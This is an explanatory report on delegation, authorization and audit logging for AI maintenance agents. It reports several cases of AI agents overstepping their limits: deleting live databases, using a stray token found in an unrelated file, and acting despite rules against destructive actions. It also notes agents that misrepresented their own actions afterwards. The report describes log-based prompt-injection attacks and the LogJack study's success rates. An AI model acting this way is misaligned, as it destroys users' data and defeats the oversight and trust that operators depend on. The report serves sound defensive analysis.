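A token records what someone approved earlier. South, Marro and colleagues (2025) propose a system of authenticated delegation that extends OAuth with a token linking a person to that person's agent. This lets organizations keep their existing sign-in systems. In *Overlaying Governance*, Ibrahim and Li (2026) object that the contents of such a token stay fixed after a server issues it, while the agent's situation keeps changing. They propose storing delegations in a central database and checking it before each action.

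The framework has six types of delegation. A full delegation passes on everything, and a scoped one passes on only some actions or resources. The others depend on a condition, expire at a set time, limit the number of further hand-overs, or require several people to agree. A delegation can combine these types. For example, the technician could let the sorting agent clear disks only while a low-disk alarm is active and only until 02:29, and allow at most one further hand-over.

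Ibrahim and Li prove that, if their assumptions hold, the system allows an agent to act only when some person has permission for that action, an unbroken chain of valid delegations leads from that person to the agent, and the agent is working in the right area. If the contractor deletes the technician's delegation to the sorting agent, the repair agent fails its next check unless it has authority through someone else.

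They also measured how long these checks take, using made-up data modelled on Google Drive and Slack. In the largest test, with 1,000 users and about 786,000 stored relationships, the median check took just under 7 milliseconds. Across all the tests, the agent rules made the median check at most 1.32 times as long, and the average up to 2.2 times as long because a few checks were slow. An agent probably takes far longer than 7 milliseconds to choose its next command, so speed is not a serious objection. But the tests ran on a single machine, which leaves out the delay of reaching another firm's server, and they didn't measure whether the rules prevented any harm.

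The larger difficulty for a contractor is that the framework assumes one central system that everyone trusts. If the contractor runs it, the hospital depends on the contractor's records. If each of the 200 clients runs its own, the contractor has to keep delegations up to date in 200 places.

### A limit that 60 agents share

Attenuation only compares each token with the one before it, so it can't control what several agents do together. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a survey of recent research, gives the example of an agent that has permission to buy one item. The agent passes the job to two sub-agents, each with permission to buy one item. Neither exceeds its own limit, but together they can buy two.

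If a faulty update filled disks at 60 clients in one night, each copy of the repair agent would have a token limited to one server, but together the copies could delete 60 archives.

In *Provable Authority*, Blackburn, Hines and colleagues (2026) propose a way to enforce a shared limit. The paper describes a payment-approval product from their own company, ChainIT, but the idea would also work for maintenance. Before each payment, the system checks the remaining budget and reserves the amount in a single step, so two agents can't spend the same money. It then issues a credential that works once, for that exact payment. If anyone changes the amount or the recipient, the credential no longer matches.

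A contractor could similarly allow five deletions of database files an hour across all its clients. The first five copies of the agent would each reserve one deletion, and the other 55 would have to wait for a technician. At most five clients would lose their archives before a technician checked, but 55 disks would keep filling. The right limit depends on which of those outcomes is worse.

Shared limits are hard to enforce with offline checks, because every server has to consult the same running total. Retries can also make that total wrong. Zhou and Zhang note that an ordinary program usually repeats a failed request unchanged, so the receiving service can recognise the duplicate. An agent that gets no reply may try a different command instead, and the service may count it as new. Revoking a token also doesn't cancel a command the agent has already sent.

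### Adapting old standards or starting again

Most of these proposals build on OAuth, which NIST, the US standards agency, also prefers. Its concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) sets out a plan to apply existing identity standards to agents. These include OAuth; SPIFFE, which gives running programs an identity they can prove; and SCIM, which creates and removes accounts across different systems. The paper also asks for public comment on questions such as how to give an agent the fewest permissions it needs when nobody can fully predict what it will do.

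The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to a conference listing, Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. NCCoE, the NIST centre behind the project, has since published a summary of them. In a blog post drawing on the same comments, NIST staff conclude that existing standards are the right foundation. They report that businesses and identity companies agreed that agents need their own identifiers and credentials. They also mention extensions already under way, including Transaction Tokens, which would carry the details of an authorization from one program to the next and help to narrow it.

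An industry coalition took a similar view in its comments to NIST. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Cybersecurity Better Identity Coalitions Submit Comments to NIST on Agentic AI*, the coalition called agents an evolution of AI rather than a new paradigm and wanted new work to focus on what makes them different. Spruce Systems (2026), an identity company, argued that the environment in which an agent runs should have both an identity and a set of permitted capabilities, a combination it called "the missing layer".

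Others want a new foundation. In a comment under NIST's post, someone from Hushmesh, which is working on its own system, argued that an agent inherits every weakness of the organization that runs it, including those in its staff, key storage and policies. These weaknesses add up when agents from several organizations work together. A standard such as OAuth can confirm who issued a token, but it can't show whether the issuer is well run.

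That argument is stronger for contractors than for a company using agents on its own systems. The hospital depends on the security of both the contractor and the AI vendor, and can inspect little of either. A new system of identifiers might let the hospital verify more of the technology, but not whether the contractor's staff were careful, and it would help only after enough contractors and clients had adopted it. Since many of them already use OAuth, adapting that standard seems the better first step.

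The hospital may still have to wait for guidance from NIST's project that covers its situation. Booth and colleagues limited the first stage to uses inside an enterprise, where an organization has more control over its agents, and left out "external agents from untrusted sources". A contractor's agent is external, but the hospital has a contract with the contractor and may not consider the agent untrusted. The first guidance will probably help contractors manage their agents more than it helps clients decide which ones to let in.

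### A narrow token can still delete the archive

The repair agent's token covers one server and two kinds of action, and it expires 15 minutes after the deletion. Its authority came from the technician, and nobody widened it during delegation. The token would pass every check for attenuation, but the agent could still use it to delete the archived transaction logs. Another comment under NIST's post made the general objection that permissions control what an agent can access, but not what it does with that access.

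A finer limit on the token could have saved the archive. Asor's format would have allowed a token that permitted deletion only under "/db/tmp/", and the server would then have refused to delete "/db/archive/". The agent might then have failed to free enough space and called the technician.

But the server can enforce such a limit only if it runs software that can interpret it. When an agent runs ordinary commands on a server, the operating system checks the account's rights, not whether the command stays within the folder named in a token. The contractor would have to replace that general access with a few specific operations, such as "delete this file", and check each one against the token.

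Zhou and Zhang describe how limits can be lost when authority is passed on. In their example, a user allows an agent to send one summary to Alice. The system records this correctly but then issues a credential that permits sending mail in general. The mail service accepts the credential as valid and would also deliver the summary to Bob. Similarly, the hospital could agree to the deletion of temporary files and end up with a "files.delete" token that isn't limited to them.

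Attenuation can't make a vague instruction at the start of the chain precise either. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a user allows a shopping assistant to "manage cart", and the token records that an agent interpreted this to include checking stock. The technician's instruction to clear low-disk tickets was at least as vague.

Another remedy is to choose a method that needs less dangerous permissions. Zhou and Zhang argue that limiting an agent's access should begin with the plan, because two ways of doing the same job may need very different permissions. The contractor could let the agent enlarge the disk but not delete anything. That might cost the hospital money, and the agent would need permission to change the server's settings. But a disk that is too large is easier to fix than a missing archive.

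Attenuation still limits the damage when an agent goes wrong. A planted instruction might lead the repair agent to delete the archive, but the agent could not use its token to create an administrator account or open another client's files. Attenuation restricts only the token, so the agent could still use any stray credentials it finds on the server.

The objection therefore shows that a narrow token does not make an agent safe, but it is a poor reason to give the agent a broad one. The contractor still has to decide which files the agent may delete. A one-line limit would have saved the archive, but whoever wrote it would have needed to know that the old files ending in ".log" should be kept, and the model did not have that information either.

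## Agents that damaged the systems they were working on

AI agents have deleted databases while using valid credentials. The best-documented case happened on 24 April 2026 at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. PocketOS's founder and Railway, the company that hosted its database, both published accounts.

### The PocketOS database

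PocketOS used Cursor, an AI programming tool, with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. According to *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, by the company's founder, Jer Crane, the agent was doing a routine job in the staging environment, where programmers test changes before customers see them. It ran into a credential that didn't match and tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at Railway. It searched for a token that would let it do this and found one in an unrelated file. It then deleted the volume, which held the live database, with a single command that took nine seconds.

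The token belonged to PocketOS. Crane had created it to add and remove web domains and did not know that it could also delete storage. Mahmoud Abdelwahab, who gives Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, agrees that the agent found the token on the customer's machine. Railway's system received a valid token and carried out the command.

Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about whether PocketOS could have used a narrower token. Crane says that every Railway token had full powers. Abdelwahab says that Railway also offered tokens limited to one workspace, project or environment, but admits that the page for creating them didn't make the choice obvious. Both are partly right, because most of Railway's narrower tokens limit where they work, not what they can do there. A token for the staging environment would have protected the live database, but if Crane needed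 to manage the live service's domains, even a narrower token might have allowed the deletion.

Railway stored the backups that PocketOS could see in the same volume as the data, so they disappeared with it. Crane restored a three-month-old copy. The next morning, rental firms had customers at the counter and no record of their bookings. Crane helped the firms rebuild the records from payments, calendars and emails. After more than 30 hours, Railway still couldn't say whether it could recover the rest. Abdelwahab later reported that PocketOS had all its data back. Railway keeps separate disaster backups off-site, but the deletion had made PocketOS's backups look unavailable.

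Crane blamed Cursor, whose advertised safeguards had not stopped the agent, and Railway, which had asked for no confirmation and kept the backups with the data. Abdelwahab blamed how the agent interpreted its task and the token's broad permissions. But Railway also changed its own system so that deletions ordered by a program now take effect after 48 hours, as deletions made on its website already did. Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026) gives the PocketOS case as the reason.

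Crane also published the explanation the agent gave when asked, and called it a confession. In it, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. The agent wrote this after the deletion, so it is weak evidence of what produced the command. But the explanation also quotes a rule against destructive actions that the user had not requested, and Crane says this rule matches PocketOS's instructions. If so, the agent deleted the volume even though its instructions included the rule.

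### Kiro at Amazon

In December 2025, engineers at Amazon's cloud business let Kiro, the company's own AI programming tool, fix a problem without supervision. The Financial Times reported in February 2026, citing four people familiar with the matter, that the agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment" it was working on. This interrupted a service for 13 hours in parts of mainland China. The agent had the same permissions as the engineer who ran it. The Verge's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent's mistake* (2026) explains that Kiro normally needs two people to sign off a change, but this time nobody required a second approval.

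Amazon blamed "user error", specifically a misconfigured role, and argued that the same thing could have happened with any tool or with manual work. It said the interruption was brief and affected only the service that shows customers what they spend, in one of its 39 regions, and that no customer had asked about it. Amazon did not explain how it restored the service. It now requires a second person to review access to live systems.

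The two explanations are compatible. The role explains why the agent could delete the environment, but not why it did. An engineer with the same role could also have deleted it, but might have looked for a less drastic fix first. Amazon employees also told the Financial Times about an earlier disruption involving another of the company's AI tools. Amazon denies that this disruption affected AWS, and too little is public to draw conclusions from it.

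### A Swedish series that an agent may not have deleted

An agent may also have caused a loss in Sweden in October 2026, but this is much less certain. Unnamed sources told the newspaper Aftonbladet that Mastiff, a production company, had given an AI agent access to the server that held the finished edit of *The Challenge Sverige*, a reality series, and that the agent had deleted the whole season. *TV4 skjuter upp premiär* (Örn, 2026) summarises the newspaper's report, which put the loss at many hundreds of days' work. The broadcaster, TV4, confirmed only a "technical breakdown" and moved the November premiere to the next year.

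TV4's programme director, Mia Lindqvist, then denied that an agent had acted on its own, and blamed human error and a failed backup. Landymore (2026), in *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show*, pointed out that her statement did not rule out AI having played some part. A few days later, Priestley (2026), in *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*, reported that TV4 had investigated and found no AI involved. The raw footage survived, so Mastiff can edit the season again.

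The reports don't describe the agent's task, the credential it used or how long the deletion took. TV4 was Mastiff's customer and may not have seen everything on Mastiff's server. But a named official and an investigation are better evidence than unnamed sources, so for now the case shouldn't count as damage by an agent.

### No public case involves a contractor

No public report seems to describe a contractor's AI agent damaging a client's systems while using valid access. Even in Aftonbladet's version of the Swedish case, the server was apparently the production company's own. The other well-known cases also happened inside one organization. In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing Replit's agent when it deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives, despite a freeze on changes, according to Fortune (2025). In March 2026, an agent deleted the database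 of DataTalks.Club, which runs online courses, while trying to remove duplicates that the agent had created by mistake. The the club's founder, Alexey Grigorev, was building a new website on infrastructure that the course platform also used, according to TechRepublic's *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*. AWS restored the data within 24 hours, after Grigorev paid for faster support.

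These cases show that an agent can destroy live data without any attacker, and that written instructions may not prevent it. They don't establish how often this happens, because nobody has published how many jobs agents finished safely in the same months, and a deleted database is more newsworthy than a routine disk cleanup.

They also can't show what happens when one firm runs the agent and another owns the data. Crane knew at once which tool had deleted the database and could publish the details without anyone's permission. The hospital might know only that its archive was gone, and its contractor would have reasons not to disclose the cause. The lack of public cases is therefore weak evidence that contractors' agents have done no harm. The lack may also reflect how few contractors had let agents do this kind of work.

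Agents can still harm people who didn't choose to use them. The rental firms that used PocketOS had no say in its programming tools. In August 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate published a notice about an AI assistant that had changed a gym's booking system to reserve classes for its user earlier than the rules allowed. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not reverse the change.

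### Repair advice planted in a log

None of these cases involved prompt injection, but outsiders have many ways to plant text in the logs that a maintenance agent reads. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (2026), which studies models that help security staff read logs, lists web addresses, email headers and the usernames people type when they try to sign in. The planted text doesn't need to look like an attack. It can be an error message with a suggested repair, because the agent is looking for the cause of a fault and a way to fix it.

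*LogJack* (Shah, 2026) measured how often AI models try to run dangerous commands planted in the logs they read. Shah wrote 32 attacks and placed them in realistic cloud logs and error reports. Some looked like official repair notes, with an invented procedure number and a command to run. Eight models faced each attack five times, for 160 trials per model. Shah's software recorded the models' commands without running them, and an attack succeeded if the model's first dangerous command exactly matched the planted one. In one version of the test, the instructions let the model fix problems, and in another they told it only to investigate and report.

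| Model | Followed the planted command when allowed to fix problems | Followed it when told only to report |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 30.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 1.9% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 0% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% | 0.6% |
| Devstral 2 123B | 15.6% | 0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 0.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0% |

Most of these attacks failed when the model was told to report and not act, but an agent under that instruction can't clear a disk. Results also differed enormously between models, and at the hospital, the contractor or its AI vendor chooses the model.

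Microsoft's filter for planted instructions caught one of the 32 attacks and Google's caught none, although both detected the same text outside a log. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never ran a planted command, but it ran some other dangerous command in 31 of its 160 trials. Shah also tested ten harmless logs five times each. Llama ran a dangerous command in 22 of those 50 trials and Claude Opus in nine, so ordinary log text can lead an agent to run dangerous commands without an attacker.

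These percentages don't predict how often attacks on real contractors would succeed. Shah ran the tests in April 2026, and newer models may resist better. Real agents may also have fewer tools than the test allowed, but a real attacker could keep rewriting the text until it worked. The 160 trials are also less informative than 160 different attacks would be, because a model often responds to the same text in the same way. GPT-4o resisted one attack all five times and followed another all five times. Claude Sonnet's score of zero is encouraging, but it is weak evidence of how the model would respond to attacks that Shah didn't write.

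### The Five Eyes advice

On 1 May 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate and other agencies from the Five Eyes intelligence partnership (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US) published guidance on agents that includes a scenario similar to the hospital's. An organization lets an agent change files across its computers to install security updates. A malicious staff member outside the IT team asks it to apply an update everywhere and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent does both because its permissions cover both. The staff member had no right to delete those logs, so the agent is a confused deputy.

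The agencies advise organizations never to give agents broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems, and to use them only for low-risk tasks. They want a person to approve actions where a mistake would do serious harm, such as resetting a system or deleting critical records. The people who design or operate the system should decide which actions those are, not the agent. The agencies also recommend holding every request to delete logs until a person reviews it, which would have stopped the hospital's agent at 02:14.

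A strict reading of the limit to low-risk tasks would keep the agent off the hospital's database server. But much maintenance needs high privileges. Installing an update, for example, means changing system files and often restarting the machine. A contractor that followed the advice could still let agents sort tickets, read logs and suggest repairs, but would have to give up most of the overnight repairs. The agencies accept that loss and tell organizations to put containment and reversibility ahead of efficiency until security practices mature.

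For some jobs, a compromise is to limit the agent to a few fixed operations, which a folder limit would also require. In the agencies' scenario, the agent could then install an approved update but could not delete firewall logs. This works less well for unusual faults, where an improvising agent is most useful, because nobody can list the necessary operations beforehand.

### Whether people read what they approve

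Human approval helps only if the person can recognise a bad request and has the patience to check. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 people who had no professional software background. Each supervised a simulated agent through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or refused every action, and another relied on a model to review them. A third set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

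People who set rules blocked a smaller share of the unwanted actions than people who judged every action, by about 20 percentage points. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions themselves. Of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead in that group, participants had personally approved 133.

With four rules each, the group must have had 35 members, who faced 35 × 7 = 245 unwanted actions. About 60% of those actions therefore went ahead. Given the 20-point difference, roughly 40% also got past the people who judged every action. Approval stopped many mistakes but was far from reliable. A contractor's technicians know more than Yan's participants did, though they may also have more requests to deal with and be more tired.

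Users also turn off approval prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. In 80 of them, the user had allowed all actions without prompts, often to avoid answering hundreds of them. In 31, the prompt showed a command without making its effect clear. Some reports had both problems. Because all 290 reports describe mishandled files, they can't show how often prompts prevented this.

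Even a careful technician may lack the information needed to judge an action. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that this information may lie outside the action itself. At the hospital, a request to delete old files ending in ".log" would not have shown that the database might need them.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which examines how software practitioners decide what to permit, suggests that approval prompts show whether an action can be undone. Before asking the technician, ordinary software could check whether another copy of the files exists. A half-asleep technician would be much less likely to approve a deletion if the prompt said it would remove the only copy of a database's recovery files. If the contractor also stopped asking about actions that are easy to reverse, the technician would see fewer requests and might read them more carefully.

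### Which remedies would have helped

| | Narrower credential | Separate backup | Delayed deletion | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | Would have prevented it, if the token had covered only domains | Railway had one, but PocketOS went without the data for more than 30 hours | Would have allowed a quick reversal | Might have prevented it, if the request had identified the live database |
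| Kiro | Would have prevented it, if the role had excluded deletion | Unclear, because the reports mention no lost data | Might have shortened the interruption | A second engineer might have refused |
| DataTalks.Club | Might have prevented it, if the credential had covered only the new website | AWS recovered the data within 24 hours | Would probably have made recovery faster | Might have prevented it, if the request had identified the course database |
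| Swedish series | Unclear | A working one would have saved the edit | Would have saved the edit, if someone noticed in time | Unclear |
| Hospital's archive (hypothetical) | Would have prevented it only with a limit on folders | Would have saved the archive | Would have saved the archive but left the disk full | Would have prevented it only if the technician recognised the files |

Narrowing the agent's own token would not have saved PocketOS's database, because the agent used a different token that it found. Stray credentials are a greater danger at a contractor, whose technicians' machines may hold credentials for many clients. According to Abdelwahab, Railway's broadest kind of token gives access to every workspace its owner belongs to. A technician who belonged to 200 clients' workspaces could therefore expose all of them by leaving one such token in a forgotten file. The contractor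 should run its agents on machines that hold only the credentials for the current job.

A backup helps only if the command that destroys the original can't reach it and someone can restore it quickly. Railway's off-site copies were out of the command's reach, but nobody could restore from them for more than a day. Mastiff apparently had a backup that didn't work. The hospital could ask its contractor to restore the database from a backup once or twice a year, which would show whether the backup works and how long restoring it takes before there is an emergency.

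Delayed deletion has a practical advantage over narrow tokens and approval, because nobody has to predict which deletion will be a mistake. But it can't take back data an agent has already sent to an outsider, and it fails if the agent can also make the deletion final. Someone also has to notice the mistake before the delay runs out. Forty-eight hours would have been plenty for PocketOS, whose customers noticed the next morning that their bookings were gone, but the hospital might not notice for months that its archive is missing.

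Files awaiting deletion still take up space on the hospital's disk. The agent could instead move the oldest files to separate storage, where it can add files but not delete them. This would free up space overnight at a small cost, and a technician could decide in the morning which files to delete. If the agent had moved the wrong ones, the technician could copy them back.

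## What the logs show and who holds them

A backup would let the hospital recover its archive, but only records can show why the agent deleted it. Many US federal agencies found they lacked such records after the SolarWinds intrusion. Twelve of the 24 major agencies gave GAO their written reviews of their responses to that intrusion and a later one through Microsoft's email software. Eight of the 12 reported that gaps in their logs had kept them from responding quickly. Some agencies had kept logs for 90 or 180 days, and others had kept none.

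Even 180 days of logs did not go back far enough. When FireEye reported the backdoor in December 2020, an agency that kept logs for 180 days had records only from mid-June, and one that kept them for 90 days had records only from mid-September. The infected updates were available only until early June, so an agency that installed one promptly had already lost its earliest records of the backdoor.

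### Logs that cost extra

The logs available to agencies that used Microsoft's cloud also depended on what they had paid for. Microsoft's *Addressing Audit Log Storage for U.S. Federal Government Customers* says the company kept most customers' audit logs for 90 days and charged extra for longer storage and better investigation tools. According to Nextgov's *Security Specialists* (2022), CISA had warned that the limited logs below the premium level might not show how the intruders had moved through an organization's network or whether they were still there.

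In April 2021, Microsoft offered federal customers a free year of the premium service. KSTP's *SolarWinds hacking campaign puts Microsoft in the hot seat* quotes Senator Ron Wyden's complaint that agencies would still have to pay more to the company "that created this cybersecurity sinkhole". Microsoft argued that customers wanted different things and could store their logs wherever they liked.

Microsoft added more logs to its standard plan after another break-in. In 2023, a China-based group got into US government email accounts, and officials said they could identify the break-ins only from logs that Microsoft sold to premium customers (Axios, *Microsoft will expand access to security logs after China-based hack*, 2023). That July, Microsoft promised standard customers detailed records of email access and more than 30 other types of log at no extra cost (*Expanding cloud logging to give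 customers deeper security visibility*, 2023). It also doubled the standard storage period to 180 days. After a six-month pilot, CISA announced that every federal agency using Microsoft's audit service would get the expanded logs.

The change helps clients who can't afford premium plans, but 180 days proved too short in 2020. A client that wants to keep records longer has to copy them elsewhere before Microsoft deletes them.

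### Two sets of federal rules

In August 2021, the White House budget office set new logging rules for federal agencies. *Improving the Federal Government’s Investigative and Remediation Capabilities Related to Cybersecurity Incidents* (Young, 2021) sorted agencies into four tiers by how fully they logged activity. An agency in tier 0 did not fully log the activity most useful for detecting threats, such as changes to accounts and passwords. Tier 1 required those logs, tier 2 added less critical ones, and tier 3 required all the logs listed in the rules. Agencies had two years to reach tier 3. They had to keep most logs for 12 months in easily accessible storage, then for another 18 months in cheaper storage.

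GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2023) found that only three of 23 agencies had reached tier 3 by the August 2023 deadline, while three were in tier 1 and 17 were in tier 0. Those 17 may still have kept many logs, because tier 0 included agencies that met only part of the basic requirement. The reasons agencies gave included a lack of staff and technical difficulties. GAO told 19 agencies to finish the work, and in May 2026 it was still waiting for sufficient evidence from all 19.

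That month, the budget office withdrew the 2021 rules. Vought (2026), in *Ensuring Effective and Efficient Agency Logging and Network Visibility*, argued that most agencies could not feasibly or affordably store vast quantities of logs "without clear utility". Under the new rules, which also cover systems that outside firms run for an agency, agencies must keep logs immediately searchable for six months and retrievable for a year. The rules are not entirely consistent, because agencies have to reach only the third of four new levels, which requires only three months of searchable logs.

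In CyberScoop's *White House charts new course for federal agencies and cybersecurity logging*, Nick Leiserson of the Institute for Security and Technology objected that withdrawing the old rules before CISA had written its new guidance gave agencies a reason to put off spending on logs. CISA published the guidance on 20 August 2026, according to *CISA's Logging Reference Architecture Is Here and the Clock Just Started* (Barmettler, 2026). Agencies therefore have until 18 December 2026 to reach the first level and until July 2027 to reach the third, so it is too early to judge whether they will do better this time.

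A modest rule that agencies follow may produce more useful records than an ambitious one that most fail to meet. But a year of logs is still too short for some break-ins. Organizations can take up to 18 months to identify an incident, according to a summary of joint guidance on event logging that Haq co-wrote.

### One deletion in three logs

At the hospital, keeping logs for longer would not have been enough, because three organizations each recorded a different part of the night's events. Simplified, their logs look like this:

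```
Hospital    02:14:07  contractor-maintenance  DELETE  /db/archive/*.log  OK

Contractor  02:10:31  ticket 48213  opened  hospital, disk 94% full
            02:14:06  ticket 48213  repair-agent  run_command
                      "rm /db/archive/*.log"

AI vendor   02:14:04  customer 5517  prompt 6,210 words, reply 31 words
```

The hospital can see that an account deleted files, but not that a ticket existed or that an agent chose the command. The contractor can see the ticket and the tool call, which is the agent's request to run a command. If the contractor saved only those, it can't tell what the model had read before choosing the command. The AI vendor may have the full prompt and reply, but its customer is the contractor, and the vendor can't tell whether the contractor's software ran the command or whether the files mattered.

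Put together, the three logs would help to separate the three possible causes of the deletion:

| | Thief with a stolen secret | Planted instruction | Agent's mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital's log | The deletion, perhaps from an unfamiliar address | The deletion | The deletion |
| Contractor's log | No matching tool call | A ticket and a tool call | A ticket and a tool call |
| AI vendor's log | No matching prompt | A prompt with the planted text in it | A prompt with no planted text |

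The separation isn't perfect. A thief who had taken over the contractor's software could open a ticket and make the agent run the command, and all three logs would look normal. Shah found that even harmless log text sometimes leads models to run dangerous commands, so a mistake can also be hard to tell from an attack.

The parties also need a way to match their log entries. Timestamps work poorly for this on a night when 60 disks fill up, because the AI vendor would have dozens of nearly identical prompts from one customer within a few minutes, and the three organizations' clocks may differ by several seconds. A shared job number solves this problem. The contractor's software creates the number when the ticket opens, attaches it to every request to the AI vendor, and includes it when the agent signs in to the hospital's server. Each party stores the number with its own entries. Young asked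 agencies to do something similar within their own systems by including a session or transaction number in each log entry.

Ordinary software should attach the number, because a model could copy the wrong one from a ticket. The hospital should also check the number against the contractor's records before relying on it. A thief who had seen an open ticket could attach its number to a deletion, but the contractor's records would contain no matching tool call.

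### A record of one command

The job number helps only if the entries it joins contain enough detail. A useful record of the deletion would have these fields:

| Field | Entry for the hospital's archive | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Job number and time | 48213, 02:14:07 | Which entries in the other logs belong to this job |
| Requester | Monitoring software on the database server | Whether a person asked for the work |
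| Client | The hospital | Whose systems and data the job involved |
| Agent identity and version | Repair agent 3.2, with the exact version of the model | Which other clients had the same agent that night |
| Instruction | The technician's standing instruction, the ticket and everything else the model read | Whether anyone planted text |
| Delegation chain | Technician, sorting agent, repair agent, with the scope and expiry time at each step | Whether authority grew along the way |
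| Permission decision | The hospital's authorization server allowed "files.delete" until 02:29 | Whose rule let the command through |
| Exact command | Delete /db/archive/*.log, matching 212 named files | What the agent tried to do |
| Result | 212 files deleted, disk now 61% full | What changed |
| Approver | None that night; the technician's standing authorization applied | Whether a person saw this command first |

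The log needs to list the file names alongside the command because the asterisk stands for any name, and once the files are gone, the command alone doesn't show which ones it matched. If nobody approved the command, the approver field should contain "none", since a blank could also mean that the software failed to record an approval. A token's "act" field supplies only the names in the delegation chain, so the contractor's software has to add the limits.

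A client could follow the federal rules closely and still lack some of these fields. Young asked for the user's name and the command "where appropriate", and Vought requires logs that identify the account used and the items destroyed. Neither asks for the instruction or the approver, and without both the hospital can't tell a planted instruction from a mistake. In February 2026, Booth and colleagues asked the public, among other things, how to log an agent's actions and intent in a tamper-proof record and how to tie each action to a person's authorization.

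The model should not write the record of an agent's work, and the agent should not be able to change it. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies recommend running agents where they have no write access to logs. In the hospital's case, an agent that looks for large, old files ending in ".log" could easily delete the record of its own work.

### Three linked entries

People can also alter records. A contractor that fears a lawsuit might want to change one number, and an intruder might want to remove a line. A hash chain makes such changes detectable. The software gives each entry a fingerprint, which it calculates from the entry itself and the fingerprint of the entry before it:

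h(n) = H(h(n−1), entry n)

Here h(n) is the fingerprint of entry n, and H is the rule for calculating it. Suppose the rule is to multiply the previous fingerprint by 7, add the number of files in the new entry, and keep the last two digits. The first entry has no predecessor, so the calculation starts from 0:

```
1  02:12  listed 340 files     7 × 0  + 340 = 340   fingerprint 40
2  02:14  deleted 212 files    7 × 40 + 212 = 492   fingerprint 92
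3  02:16  counted 128 files    7 × 92 + 128 = 772   fingerprint 72
```

If someone later changes 212 to 2, the second calculation gives 282 and a fingerprint of 82, which doesn't match the stored 92. If they also change the 92 to 82, the third calculation gives 702 and a fingerprint of 02, which doesn't match the stored 72.

(This rule is far too simple for real use. Changing 212 to 12 would leave the fingerprint at 92, and nobody would notice. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, which take in every character of the entry and make it impractical to find a different entry with the same fingerprint.)

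Someone who controls the whole log can still recalculate every fingerprint after the change and produce a chain with no visible fault. The contractor therefore has to give the latest fingerprint to somebody else. If it sends 72 to the hospital at 02:20, it can't later substitute a chain that ends in 02 without the hospital being able to tell. It could still alter entries added since then, so it should send a new fingerprint every few minutes.

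An intact chain also doesn't show that the entries were true when the software wrote them. If the software had recorded two deletions instead of 212, or left out a command, the chain would still be intact. The hospital can catch either error only by comparing the chain with its own server's log. The chain doesn't identify who wrote an entry either, which would take a digital signature.

### The agent's account of its reasons

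Asking the agent why it deleted the archive might fill the gaps correctly, but the answer has the same weakness as the PocketOS agent's confession, because the model writes it after the deletion. The model draws on the text of the session and the wording of the question, so a question that assumes a blunder can lead the model to admit one. The Australian Signals Directorate also warns that some AI systems have given false information or misrepresented their own actions.

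According to Help Net Security's *CISA's logging guidance works beyond government*, CISA's August 2026 guidance similarly treats the output of AI tools that help staff analyse logs as derived data, not as an authoritative record of events. CISA wants agencies to keep the original record alongside the output so that people can check and challenge the result. An agent's explanation of its actions should be treated the same way. If the agent writes that it thought the archive contained old error reports, an investigator can check that claim against the file names the agent saw.

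Notes the model wrote before the command are somewhat better evidence, because they could have influenced what it did next. They may still leave out the real cause, and some AI vendors give customers only a summary.

An experiment would be more informative than either. If the contractor saved the complete, exact prompt, it could run the same version of the model on that prompt 20 times on a test server, then 20 more times with the suspicious line removed. If the model deletes the archive in 15 of the first 20 runs and in none of the others, the line was very probably the cause. One repeat would show little, since the same prompt can produce different actions. The experiment may become impossible once the AI vendor retires that version of the model.

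### Guidance on accountability and the EU AI Act

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners treat accountability as a separate kind of risk. In their example, several agents approve payments or update records together, and nobody can work out which part of the decision caused an error because each agent made only part of it and the logs are in fragments. Tools can add to the problem by acting where the organization has no monitoring. The agencies advise developers to keep one unified audit log of everything that passes between agents, to record tool use in a form people can read, and to stop agents from passing on authority without an expiry time and a record of who granted it.

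They also want operators to monitor agents' internal processes, though they admit this can produce enormous, repetitive logs. That advice is awkward after the US government's experience with its 2021 rules. For a contractor, though, the amount of data looks manageable. If 200 clients have three jobs a day each, and each job produces 20 kilobytes of structured records and 2 megabytes of prompts, replies and command output, a year's logs come to about 4.4 gigabytes of records and 438 gigabytes of text, which would fit on one ordinary hard drive. The text's contents are a bigger worry than its size, because they may include passwords and patients' details.

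The European Union's AI Act requires automatic event logging only for AI systems that it classes as high-risk. The provider and the organization that uses the system must each keep the logs under their control for at least six months. In 2026, EU lawmakers agreed to postpone these duties. The start date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the act lists, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in products, such as lifts, that other EU safety laws cover.

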